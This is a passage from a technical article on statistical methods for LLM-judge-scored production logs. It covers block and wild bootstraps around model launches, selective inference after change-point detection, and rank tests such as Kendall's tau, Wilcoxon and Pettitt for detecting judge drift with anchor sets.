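Resampling in blocks improved the intervals a lot when the values were dependent and made them barely worse when the values were independent. With φ = 0.9, the intervals still missed the true mean about 30% of the time instead of 10%. The long-run variance of that series is 19 times the variance of a single value, so 200 values contain about as much information about the mean as 10 or 11 independent ones. The best expected block length for the stationary bootstrap is about 26 rows, so 200 rows make fewer than eight blocks of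 that length.

The *sieve bootstrap*, in the last column, fits an autoregressive model to the series, resamples the model's errors and uses them to generate new series. It did better on the autoregressive series, partly because they matched the form of its model. Sixty days of data would not be enough to tell whether the daily means of a production log also match that form.

Other studies found the same weakness. In *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026), the block bootstrap reached its nominal coverage only when the series contained enough independent information, because it makes no correction for small samples. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) applied a block bootstrap to simulated draws from a statistical model. Its intervals for some quantities contained the true value too rarely, and the paper suggests that the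 default blocks of 10 draws were too short.

Shao and Politis (2012), in *Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap*, give a correction for simple estimates. The usual theory assumes that b = ℓ/n, the share of the log that one block occupies, is close to zero. For four-day blocks in a 60-day log, b is 0.067. They worked out how the bootstrap's p-values behave when b is not negligible, then chose more extreme percentiles for the ends of the interval to compensate.

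Shao and Politis tested the method on series of 100 values with blocks of 3 to 16, which gives 33 to 6 blocks. The ordinary intervals covered the true mean too rarely, and more rarely still as dependence grew stronger. The corrected intervals were only slightly wider, and their coverage was closer to 95%. In one series with negative correlation between neighbours, the corrected intervals covered the mean too often, which is a less serious fault. The correction should suit an average of daily scores, since Shao and Politis fitted it for values of b up to 0.2. They did not test it on an estimate that includes a refitted isotonic function.

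No block length works for a series with *long memory*, in which correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Such a series has no finite long-run variance to estimate. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) used simulated series with strong memory to test whether prediction intervals had their stated coverage. With about a million observations and blocks of roughly 10,000, the moving block bootstrap rejected a correct claim 44% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A variance estimator from the same family as Newey–West did equally badly. Drawing blocks independently treats distant parts of the series as unrelated, although long memory keeps them correlated. A shortage of blocks was not the cause, since there were about 100.

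The paper's own method, block sampling, rejected the claim 5.65% of the time on the same data. It compares the error of the whole series with the errors in blocks, without joining the blocks into a new series. Its rejection rate was as high as 13.85% with shorter series, so a team with a few weeks of logs could not rely on it either.

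## Bootstrap intervals when a launch falls inside the window

Block bootstraps treat every stretch of the log as a sample of the same system. If a launch falls inside the window, the bootstrap counts the difference between the two models as dependence, which usually makes the standard error too large.

In the running example, mean quality rises from 0.70 to 0.76 on day 31 of 60, and the rows are otherwise independent. A bootstrap with one-day blocks draws 60 days at random. One resample might contain 36 days of the new model and 24 of the old, with a mean near 0.736, and another might contain the reverse, with a mean near 0.724. The real log has 30 days of each because the company launched on day 31, so this variation in the mix is not part of the uncertainty in the window average. The variation in the mix gives the resampled means a standard deviation of 0.0039, about twice the correct standard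 error of 0.0018.

### The size of the inflation

Suppose a share a of the window comes before the launch, and the launch raises the mean by d. Relative to the pooled mean, the expected value is too low by (1 − a)d before the launch and too high by ad after it. Two rows that are close together nearly always come from the same side, so their deviations have the same sign. The average product of these deviations is

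a × (1 − a)²d² + (1 − a) × a²d² = a(1 − a)d².

The launch therefore adds about a(1 − a)d² to the covariance at every short distance. With blocks of ℓ rows, the bootstrap's covariance weights of 1 − k/ℓ add up to exactly ℓ, counting both directions and k = 0. The estimated long-run variance is then

Ω̂ ≈ Ω + ℓ × a(1 − a)d².

In the running example, a is 0.5 and d is 0.06, so each covariance rises by 0.0009. The correct Ω is 0.04.

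| Block length | Estimated Ω | Standard error | Multiple of correct value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 row | 0.041 | 0.0018 | 1.0 | 0.726 to 0.734 |
| 1 day (200 rows) | 0.22 | 0.0043 | 2.3 | 0.722 to 0.738 |
| 4 days | 0.76 | 0.0080 | 4.4 | 0.714 to 0.746 |
| 7 days | 1.30 | 0.0104 | 5.7 | 0.710 to 0.750 |

The formula slightly overstates the effect for long blocks, because some of them straddle the launch and their means combine data from both models. Circular seven-day blocks would give a standard error a little over five times the correct value.

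All of these intervals are centred on 0.73, and none contains the mean quality of either model. With circular blocks, no block length would change that, because even the widest interval, from blocks of about 22 days, runs only from 0.704 to 0.756. That interval would still give a team the wrong answer for the current value, although its width makes it look cautious.

A team that does want the window average loses precision by using seven-day blocks. Suppose the company has promised a customer an average quality of at least 0.72. The observed 0.73 is 5.5 standard errors above that target using the correct standard error, but only about one using the standard error from seven-day blocks.

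### Which changes a block bootstrap tolerates

A block bootstrap does not require strict stationarity. Gonçalves and White (2002), in *The Bootstrap of the Mean for Dependent Heterogeneous Arrays*, studied the moving blocks bootstrap and the stationary bootstrap on series whose distribution changes over time. They proved that the bootstrap variance approaches the correct variance plus the variance the bootstrap would give if it resampled the rows' expected values without any noise. This extra term is zero if the expected values are all equal, even if the variance and the pattern of dependence change. A launch that made scores more erratic without moving their average would therefore do little harm.

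Gonçalves and White also allow small changes in the mean, provided that the average squared deviation of the expected values from their overall mean shrinks faster than 1/ℓ as the log grows. For a single launch, that average is a(1 − a)d². It does not shrink if the launch stays at the same fraction of the window, so the condition fails for a launch of any fixed size.

The condition describes what happens as a log grows without limit, but the formula for Ω̂ also shows how large a shift is tolerable in a finite log. In the running example with independent rows, one-day blocks overstate the standard error by less than 5% if the shift is below about 0.009. With seven-day blocks, the limit is about 0.003, a shift few teams would notice.

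If the company keeps the new model and continues logging, *a* falls toward zero and the condition eventually holds, but this can take a long time. With 30 days of the old model and a full year of the new one, one-day blocks would still give a standard error 1.5 times the correct value. Dropping the 30 days of old-model logs would be simpler.

Regular cycles are less of a problem than launches. *Convolved subsampling estimation with applications to block bootstrap* (2017) cites a proof that the block bootstrap works, under suitable conditions, for series whose means and covariances are nearly periodic. A seven-day block contains every weekday once, wherever it starts, so a steady weekly pattern does not make the block means differ.

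### Contaminated covariances and apparent long memory

The same problem affects the Newey–West estimator. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, derive the effect for any number of shifts. In a long series, if the mean is constant within each period, every estimated covariance is too high by the same amount. This amount is the product of two periods' shares of the log and the squared difference between their means, summed over every pair of periods. With two periods, it is a(1 − a)d².

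Steady drift also inflates the standard error. In the version of the running example where quality rises by 0.002 a day, the daily expected values have a variance of 0.0012. One-day blocks would raise the estimate of Ω to 0.28 and make the standard error 2.6 times too large.

Because the excess is the same at every distance, estimators that include more distances accumulate more of it. Casini and colleagues add that "fixed-b" methods, which keep the bandwidth at a fixed share of the sample, are so far valid only for stationary data. Shao and Politis based their correction for logs with few blocks on the same principle, so a team should not expect it to fix an interval that spans a launch.

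An inflated variance can also make the change that caused it harder to detect. Suppose a team compares the two halves of the log and divides the difference by a standard error based on the pooled Ω̂. The difference of 0.06 is 16 standard errors with the correct variance, but only 2.9 with seven-day blocks. Even a shift of 0.6 would barely raise this ratio, because the standard error grows almost in proportion to the shift. The ratio cannot exceed roughly the square root of the number of blocks, which here is also 2.9.

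Choosing the block length automatically makes the problem worse. In the running example, the rows are independent, but the launch raises the expected sample correlation between consecutive daily means to nearly 0.8. If all the sample correlations equalled their expected values, the Politis–White rule would choose blocks of ten days or more, although one-day blocks would be enough.

Correlations that fade this slowly are the usual sign of long memory. Diebold and Inoue (2001), in *Long Memory and Regime Switching*, showed that a series whose mean shifts only rarely is easily confused with a long-memory series, even in very large samples. The working-paper version, *Long Memory and Structural Change* (1999), includes a simulated series of 10,000 values in which the mean had a 1% chance of shifting at each step. A standard estimator gave a memory parameter of 0.785, where 0 means short memory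 and 1 means a random walk.

Long memory can also be mistaken for a change. Krämer and Sibbertsen, in *Testing for Structural Changes in the Presence of Long Memory*, found that common tests for a change easily make this error if the analyst uses the standard critical values. Sixty days of scores are therefore a poor basis for deciding between the two explanations, and a release record is much better evidence. The distinction matters because splitting the log helps only if there was a launch.

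### Splitting the log at recorded launches

If the team knows when the launch happened, it can resample each period separately:

1. Divide the log at the recorded launch dates.
2. Draw blocks from the first period only, until the resample has as many days as that period. Do the same for every other period.
3. Calculate the mean for each period, and any combination of them that the team wants to report.
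4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and take the standard deviation of each result as its standard error.

Every resample now has 30 days of each model. With one-day blocks, the standard error of the window average is close to the correct 0.0018. The team probably wanted the new model's mean and its improvement over the old model. The mean is 0.76, with a standard error of 0.0026 and a 95% interval from 0.755 to 0.765. The improvement is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.0037 and a 95% interval from 0.053 to 0.067.

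Splitting the log at the launch leaves fewer blocks in each period. Suppose the daily means follow the autoregressive series with φ = 0.5 from the earlier sections, now with a launch on day 31. The correct standard error for one 30-day period is 0.0098. Circular four-day blocks would typically give 0.0074, which is 25% too small, compared with 21% for a stationary log of 60 days. If the product changes every week, the periods are too short for any block bootstrap. The team would then have to pool periods whose differences it believes to be small, or estimate the dependence from a longer stretch with fewer changes.

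If the logs have a version field, a team can average the two versions separately during a staged rollout, but it should still resample whole days. The same incidents and news affect both versions on a given day, and resampling their rows independently would lose the resulting correlation. Without a version field, the safest option is to leave out the rollout days.

If reviewers labelled 5% of the 12,000 rows, each period has about 300 labels. Fitting a separate calibration function to each period is safe but noisy. Fitting one function to all 600 labels is more precise, but the team should first check that the residuals average zero in each period. With 300 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.10, the mean residual has a standard error of about 0.006, so this check could miss an error a tenth the size of the launch effect. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest checking the residuals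 within each tenth of the score range, because errors at high and low scores can cancel in the overall mean. If the function passes, the team can refit it to the labels from both periods in every resample while still drawing the blocks separately from each period.

### Bootstraps for gradual change

Splitting does not help when quality drifts without an identifiable event. *Locally Stationary Processes and the Local Block Bootstrap* (2003) argues that neither the block bootstrap nor the stationary bootstrap can be applied directly to such a series. *Local block bootstrap* (Paparoditis and Politis, 2002) introduced an alternative, the local block bootstrap, which fills each position in the resample with a block that started at nearly the same time in the original series. For example, with one-day blocks and a limit of five days either way, day 20 of the resample can be any original day from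 15 to 25.

In the steadily improving log, this version would give a standard error of about 0.0019, close to the correct value of 0.0018, while ordinary one-day blocks would give 0.0048. An unrecorded launch would also inflate the standard error less, because only the ten days nearest the launch could exchange places with days from the other side. In the running example, the standard error would be about 0.0022 instead of 0.0043.

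Paparoditis and Politis proved that the local block bootstrap works for a series with a constant mean and a changing variance. *Local block bootstrap inference for trending time series* (2013) extends the proof to a slowly changing mean, without requiring the trend to be removed first. Both proofs require blocks much longer than the dependence, a local window much longer than the blocks, and a log much longer than the local window. These conditions are hard to meet with a 60-day log. If dependence lasts several days, four-day blocks from an 11-day local window would overlap so much that the standard error would probably be too small.

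The *dependent wild bootstrap*, from Shao (2010), in *The dependent wild bootstrap*, leaves every row in its place and changes its value:

1. Subtract the estimated mean from each value, which leaves a deviation.
2. Draw a random multiplier for each deviation. The multipliers have mean zero and variance one, and those close together in time are correlated.
3. Multiply each deviation by its multiplier and add the mean back.
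4. Recalculate the estimate, and repeat.

Because neighbouring multipliers tend to be similar, a run of low scores usually stays low or becomes a run of high ones. Rows keep their dates, so the method adapts easily to irregularly spaced data, such as a log with outages or blocked requests.

Shao developed the method for stationary series, and it does not by itself remove the effect of a launch. If the team subtracts the pooled mean in step 1, all the deviations before the launch are too low and all those after it are too high. The correlated multipliers then inflate the variance much as blocks do. Subtracting each period's own mean avoids this. *A Wild Bootstrap for Dependent Data* presents a related method that remains valid when the variance changes and the form of the dependence is unknown.

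For gradual drift, the team can subtract a smooth curve. Friedrich, Smeekes and Urbain (2020), in *Autoregressive wild bootstrap inference for nonparametric trends*, fit such a curve and multiply the residuals by draws from a first-order autoregressive series. They used this method to put confidence bands around the trend in daily ethane measurements from the Swiss Alps, a series with almost 70% of its values missing. For a production log, such a band would show a range of plausible values for each day's mean quality, which is closer to what an engineer wants than an interval for the window average.

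Two assumptions behind these bootstrap intervals are doubtful for production logs. The first is that the trend is smooth, so a launch would require separate curves before and after it. The second is that missing values are unrelated to short-term fluctuations in the series. This is plausible when clouds cause gaps in a weather station's data, but not when a safety filter blocks the requests a model would have answered badly.

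Wild bootstraps are also hard to combine with a calibration function, because they alter values instead of resampling whole rows. It is not obvious how to alter a judge score and its label together before refitting an isotonic function. For judge-scored logs, it is easier to resample blocks within recorded periods.

### Finding the split in the same data

When there is no release record, a team might search the log for the day that best divides it, then compute an interval for the difference between the two sides. That interval will contain the true difference less often than its stated confidence level, because the search picks the day with the largest standardised difference, and even a log with no change will show a large gap there. With 60 independent daily means, there are 59 places to split, and the largest difference would be significant at the usual 5% level in roughly half of all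 logs that contain no change. *TUNE* (2024) uses the common name for this mistake, "double dipping".

*Selective inference* corrects the test by taking the search into account. Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019), in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, ask how often a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance among datasets in which the algorithm finds the same change point. Their calculation has three steps:

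1. Measure the gap between the mean before the detected change and the mean after it.
2. Move the two sides closer together or further apart, leaving the rest of the data as it is, and find every gap at which the algorithm would still report this change point.
3. Compute the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, given that it is one of those gaps.

Suppose a search of the 60-day log reports a change on day 31 with a gap of 0.010. The ordinary standard error is 0.0037, so the usual test gives a p-value of 0.006. Suppose also that the algorithm would have reported this change only if the gap were at least 0.008 in either direction, and that a gap that large occurs by chance with probability 0.029. The selective p-value is then 0.006 divided by 0.029, or about 0.2, which is weak evidence for a change. A gap of 0.06 would still be overwhelming evidence after the same correction.

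*Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) illustrates the benefit with 100 simulated points containing one real change. With the detection method tuned to report two changes, only the real one had a small selective p-value.

The correction reduces power, and the size of the reduction depends on how much of the search the test holds fixed. An earlier method also fixed the order in which the algorithm found the change points and the direction of every change. Jewell and colleagues showed that fixing these was unnecessary. In one simulated example, the test without those two conditions identified five more real changes and no additional false ones. They also offer a test that compares only a fixed number of observations on each side of the detected change. This test suits a team that wants to know whether something happened within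 a week of day 31 and does not need the exact day.

The main weakness of Jewell and colleagues' method for production logs is that it assumes independent, normally distributed noise. If the daily means depend on one another, a few bad days in a row can look like a change in the system, and the selective p-value will still be too small. According to *TUNE*, most selective methods also focus on shifts in the mean of normal data, and adapting them to another detection algorithm takes substantial work. *TUNE* proposes a method that is meant to work with any detection algorithm.

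A simpler alternative is to split the data, using every second row to find the change and the remaining rows to measure it. This works for independent rows, but when all the rows from a day share the same incidents, both halves will show the same misleading gap.

A recorded launch date avoids the problem because the company chose it without looking at the scores that followed. Ordinary intervals for the two periods are then valid if they account for dependence. The date no longer avoids the problem if the team sees a jump in a chart and then searches the release notes for a change near it. With several patches a week, there will nearly always be one. It is safer to decide which kinds of release start a new period before looking at the scores.

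## Detecting judge drift from the ranks of rescored items

The rise from 0.70 to 0.76 in the running example could come from a better model, easier requests or a more lenient judge, and live scores alone cannot show which. An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of stored requests and responses that the current judge rescores at intervals. Because the requests x and responses a stay the same, only the judge factor, pₜ(s | x, a), can change the distribution of the scores. "The judge" here includes its prompt, its settings and the service that runs it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this property to build a sequential alarm from anchors with human labels. The rank tests below need only the old and new scores.

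### Kendall's tau on six anchors

Suppose a judge scored six anchors in January and again in March.

| Anchor | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.85 |

*Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree. A pair of anchors is concordant if the same one scores higher both times, and discordant if the order reverses. With n anchors,

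τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Six anchors make 15 pairs. Only B–C and E–F changed order, so 13 pairs agree, 2 disagree, and τ = (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest computing tau between the historical and current rankings "with a permutation p-value" as an optional diagnostic, but they do not say what to permute. The ordinary permutation test shuffles one of the two columns and calculates how often the resulting tau is at least as high as the observed one. Of the 720 possible orders of six anchors, one has no discordant pairs, five have one and 14 have two. If the observed ranking has two discordant pairs, the one-sided p-value is 20/720, or 0.028.

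That small p-value is evidence of agreement. The null hypothesis of the ordinary test is that the two rankings are unrelated, so a team that raised an alarm whenever p fell below 0.05 would get alarms from a stable judge but rarely from one that scored at random. Raising an alarm when p is above 0.05 instead would hardly help, because with 220 anchors and no ties, the tau of two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of only 0.045. A judge whose tau had fallen to 0.10 would still show statistically significant agreement with its earlier scores.

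### The reference for an unchanged judge

The useful baseline is the tau between repeated runs of the same judge, which is usually well below 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges gave consistent verdicts 86% of the time across repeated trials at a sampling temperature of 1. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3, the most self-consistent judge on one benchmark, gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61% of cases.

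A team can build the reference as follows:

1. Before monitoring begins, score the whole anchor set in 19 separate runs, with the settings used in production.
2. At each check, make one new run, which brings the total to 20.
3. For every run, average its tau with the other 19.
4. Raise an alarm if the new run has the lowest average.

If the judge has not changed, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to come last, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 in 20. This is also a permutation test, but it permutes the labels "old" and "new" across runs instead of shuffling anchors. Using five old runs and five new ones takes half as many runs and allows 126 distinct splits, so the p-value can be as low as 0.008. For comparison, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured its judge's stability by scoring 200 instances per task ten times each.

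The runs must be comparable. Averaging three calls per anchor reduces noise and raises tau, so an averaged run should be compared only with other averaged runs. Nineteen runs made within ten minutes may all reach the same servers, which would make the reference too narrow because it would miss variation between days. Spreading the runs over two weeks captures that variation, but the provider may change the judge in the meantime. A team that hosts an open-weight judge itself can largely avoid that risk.

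In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured both kinds of tau on a few hundred machine-learning research proposals. Their judges were dated GPT snapshots and open-weight models with fixed weights.

| Change of judge | Old judge with itself | New judge with itself | Old with new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
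| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | not measured | 0.82 | 0.66 |

In every row, two versions agreed with each other less than a version agreed with itself, but the gap was small for Qwen. Judging by these figures, an unchanged judge could easily produce the 0.73 from the six anchors. The ordinary permutation test would find agreement in the other three rows and probably even in the third.

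A fall in tau also doesn't show which version ranks better, so a team needs trusted labels to find out. Gemma 4's ranking differed greatly from Gemma 3's, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' soundness ratings, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight judges. A newer version isn't necessarily better, however. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found no consistent improvement across releases, and Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases in any of their nine tests.

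Tau can also be used on live rows that have labels or scores from a second judge. *Testing for Changes in Kendall's Tau* (2012) gives a test for whether the tau between two series changes over time, and the test allows for serial dependence. On live rows, however, it would react to a new mix of responses as well as to judge drift.

### Shifts that leave the order intact

If the March judge had added 0.05 to every January score, no pair of items would have changed order and tau would be 1, but every average computed from that judge's scores would be 0.05 too high.

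The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* detects this kind of shift. It takes the difference between the new and old score of each anchor, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Here all six differences are positive, so the sum is 21, the maximum. Under the null hypothesis we want to test, that the judge has not changed, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so all 64 possible patterns of signs are equally likely. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, are this extreme, so p = 2/64 = 0.031. At least six anchors are needed to reach the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value with five is 2/32, or 0.063.

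Pure shifts in severity seem to be common. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points. Correlation, like tau, ignores a constant offset. The study also compared five pairs of judge versions, and the mean score moved by +45, −133, −19, +125 and −71 points. All five shifts were statistically significant in a sign-flip test on the paired differences, corrected for five comparisons. The direction was unpredictable, with one Claude Sonnet update making the judge more lenient and the next making it much stricter.

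Both tests miss some changes. Suppose the new judge stretches the scale around 0.6, so that the six January scores become 0.24, 0.42, 0.54, 0.72, 0.84 and 0.96. The order is unchanged, so tau is 1. Three differences are negative and three are positive, with similar sizes, so the signed-rank test gives p = 0.91. A team that counts responses below 0.5 as failures might not notice the change, but a team that counts responses above 0.95 as excellent would see that number rise.

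Similarly, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.11 standard deviations on average over the whole pool, a difference small enough to be chance. But when Zhang and Yang divided the proposals into thirds by reviewers' ratings, Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 on the weakest third and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest. Running the signed-rank test separately on weak and strong anchors would catch this pattern, provided the team defines the groups in advance and by something other than the scores under test. Grouping anchors by a noisy old score could hide the pattern, because unusually low scores tend to rise on a second run and unusually high ones tend to fall, which would offset a shift like Gemma 4's.

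### Coarse scores and ties

Many judges use a scale with five or ten points, so ties are frequent, and they affect each statistic differently. Suppose a new judge gives 0.7 to anchors A to E and 0.9 to F. Only the five pairs that include F are untied, and all five are concordant. The formula above gives 5/15, or 0.33. A common variant, tau-b, corrects the denominator for ties and gives 0.58. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma ignores tied pairs and gives 1. The baseline and the current value are therefore comparable only if they use the same statistic. If the judge gives every anchor the same score, tau-b is zero divided by zero, and a monitoring script that skips undefined values would raise no alert even though the judge no longer distinguishes between the anchors.

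This is close to what happened when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so the score no longer carried information. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and its lists of defects separated good proposals from flawed ones at least as well as 3.1's did. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same judge worked normally on code reviews. Teams therefore have to test a judge with the exact prompt and type of content they use.

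The signed-rank test can handle ties but loses information. Its usual form drops anchors whose score did not change, which were 46% of the 48 anchors for the Mistral pair. The remaining anchors still gave a p-value of 0.0004. This result correctly indicates a change, but it could be mistaken for an ordinary shift towards leniency, which recalibration might fix. Recalibration cannot recover differences that no longer appear in the judge's scores.

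For this reason Zhang and Yang check for the three failures in a fixed order. If more than half the scores take one value, or if the judge barely separates known good anchors from known bad ones, they advise against using the judge. If tau between versions is lower than each judge's agreement with itself, they advise rescoring the old items or keeping the old judge. If neither problem appears but more than 10% of anchors cross the pass mark, they recalibrate. The thresholds are conventions that they formalised after seeing much of their data. With the thresholds unchanged, the checks gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of commercial judges, GPT and DeepSeek, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

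### Comparing windows and searching for a change point

A team might rescore a few anchors every day instead of rescoring the whole set at once. The *Mann–Whitney test* then compares the scores from two time windows. It pairs every earlier score with every later one and computes the share of pairs in which the later score is higher, counting ties as half. If nothing has changed, the expected share is one half.

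The Mann–Whitney test ignores which anchor produced which score, which can lose most of the information in the data. With 0.05 added to all six January scores, the later score is higher in only 21 of the 36 pairs, and p = 0.70, compared with 0.031 for the signed-rank test, because the differences between anchors are larger than the shift. Subtracting each anchor's baseline average first and comparing the deviations fixes this. On live scores, the Mann–Whitney test detects a change in any of the factors, so it can't isolate judge drift any better than a chart of live averages can.

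The Mann–Whitney test needs a dividing date. *Pettitt's test* searches for one. In the form given in *Bootstrap Pettitt test for detecting change point in hydroclimatological data* (2024), it computes for every possible split t of a series of T values

Uₜ = the sum of sgn(earlier value − later value) over all pairs on opposite sides of the split,

where sgn is +1, 0 or −1. The largest absolute value, K, marks the most likely change point, and its approximate p-value is

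p ≈ 2 exp(−6K² / (T³ + T²)).

This allows for the search, but the test is weak near the ends of the series. Suppose a series has 60 daily averages of anchor deviations, and the judge changes so sharply that every later value exceeds every earlier one. Six days after the change, K is about 54 × 6 = 324 and p is 0.11. The test reaches the 5% level only on the seventh day, with K = 371 and p = 0.047. A Mann–Whitney test at a date fixed in advance would give a p-value of about 0.00000004 after six days. The gap arises partly because Pettitt's test searches over all possible dates, and partly because Uₜ varies less near the ends and Pettitt's statistic doesn't adjust for this. *Note on a non-parametric method for change-point detection* (2025) found the original slightly more powerful for changes near the middle, while versions that divide by the standard deviation could be clearly more powerful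 elsewhere. The standardised version is the better choice for a team that wants to detect a change from last week.

Both tests suit abrupt changes. *MSR-CP* (2026), a study of rainfall, makes the same point about such change-point methods and recommends regression for gradual trends. For slow judge drift, a simple alternative is to compute Kendall's tau, the basis of the Mann–Kendall trend test, between the anchor deviations and the date.

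A *sequential rank chart* records the rank of each new deviation among all t deviations so far. If the deviations are independent and come from one continuous distribution, this rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to t, whatever the distribution's shape. The chart keeps a running sum of each rank minus its expected value, resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen limit. A second chart does the same for low ranks. If the alarm is slow, the signal fades because shifted deviations join the comparison group. After 100 unshifted deviations and 100 shifted ones, a new shifted deviation would on average rank only about three quarters of the way up, even if every shifted deviation exceeded every unshifted one. Ranking new deviations against a frozen baseline avoids this fading, but the ranks are then no longer independent because they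 all depend on the same baseline sample.

Serial dependence causes false alarms in all three methods. The anchors never change, but their scores on nearby days can be correlated because a judge's service might run on different hardware for a few days, or a provider might test a new version on part of its traffic. If daily deviations follow an autoregressive series with φ = 0.5, a Mann–Whitney test between two long windows with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 25%. *Change-Point Detection under Dependence Based on Two-Sample U-Statistics* (2013) reports simulations in which change-point tests designed for independent data rejected far too often as positive autocorrelation grew. With strong dependence, even versions with a block-based correction gave too many false alarms, though the rank version gave fewer than the one based on means.

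*Rank-based change-point analysis for long-range dependent time series* (2020) notes that Pettitt's test assumes independent observations and studies two remedies. One divides the statistic by a measure of the series' own variation, and the other computes critical values from shorter stretches of the series. Both need a fairly long record. Strictly, a temporary change of hardware also changes the judge, so some of these "false" alarms reflect real but short-lived changes. Requiring a second run on another day before acting would remove many of them.

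### Testing the judge's outputs directly

Ranks can also show whether the model behind an interface is the one the provider names. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare a commercial service with a trusted local copy of the same open-weight model:

1. Send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once, and to the local copy 100 times.
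2. Score every response by how unusual its words are for the local copy. The score averages the logarithm of each token's place in the local copy's list of likely next tokens.
3. For each prompt, find the share of local responses that score below the service's response. If some score exactly the same, add a random fraction of their share.
4. Test whether the 100 resulting ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures the distance between the observed and the even distribution.

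If the models are identical, the service's response is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones. The random fraction in step 3 keeps this true when scores tie. For example, if 60 of 100 local responses score lower and 10 score the same, the rank is a random number between 0.60 and 0.70.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that secretly sent some traffic to another model. They averaged the detection rate over all shares of substituted traffic, from none to all. For versions compressed to 4 bits per weight, the average was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.64 for Llama and 0.59 for Mistral, compared with 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 for an earlier test that compares text character by character. Hidden jailbreaking instructions were easier to detect, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90. No method reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

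In audits of real services, the rank test flagged Llama from two providers in 96% and 99% of trials, but flagged the same models run locally on a different processor in only 6% to 9%. The earlier test flagged one Mistral service in every trial because each response was missing a space at the start. The rank test flagged that service in only 19% of trials.

The method's main limitation for judge monitoring is that it needs a local copy of the model, which rules out closed models. Later methods instead compare a service's current behavior with its past behavior. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the token probabilities that some services return, and can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output text. It looks for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, because a slight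 change in the model then alters the output. The paper reports a cost about one thirtieth that of the next-best method of this kind.

Such tests may be too sensitive to serve as drift alarms on their own, since a tiny change in the model may not change any scores. They take little compute, so they are better used to trigger rescoring of the anchors.

The uniformity idea also works on the scores themselves. A team can store, say, 50 baseline scores for each anchor and rank each new score among them, breaking ties at random. A shift in the scores pushes the ranks towards one end. The stretched scale, which tau and the signed-rank test did not detect, would push the ranks of weak anchors towards 0 and those of strong anchors towards 1. A uniformity test can detect this pattern if there are enough anchors.

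### Choosing, sizing and renewing anchors

Anchors should cover the range of quality, response length and topic in the live log, with extra items near any pass mark. Zhang and Yang used 48 anchors, of which 12 were known to be good, 12 were known to be flawed and 24 were ordinary. When they drew smaller sets at random from all 48, 62% of the sets of eight could not be used to compare good items with flawed ones. When they kept the three groups in proportion, sets of 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94% of the time for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

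To have an 80% chance of detecting a mean shift of size δ at the 5% level, a paired t-test needs about 7.8 × (s/δ)² anchors, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The signed-rank test needs about 5% more if the differences are roughly normal. With s = 0.10, detecting the lenient judge's shift of 0.06 in the running example would take 22 anchors, but a shift of 0.02 would take about 196. Sunkavalli's results follow the same pattern. In that study, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point change needed about 100.

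An anchor set that detects change well may still misestimate its effect on live scores. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on the wider pool. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift, which was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the pool. A team that finds drift should therefore rescore a random sample of recent live rows before correcting any averages.

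Rescoring must follow the same path as live scoring but bypass any score cache like Airbnb's, which would return the old scores and make every judge look perfectly stable. Anchors should also stay out of public datasets. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the research proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5, and the gap between the versions was larger on recognised items. The recognised proposals were older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause of the larger gap.

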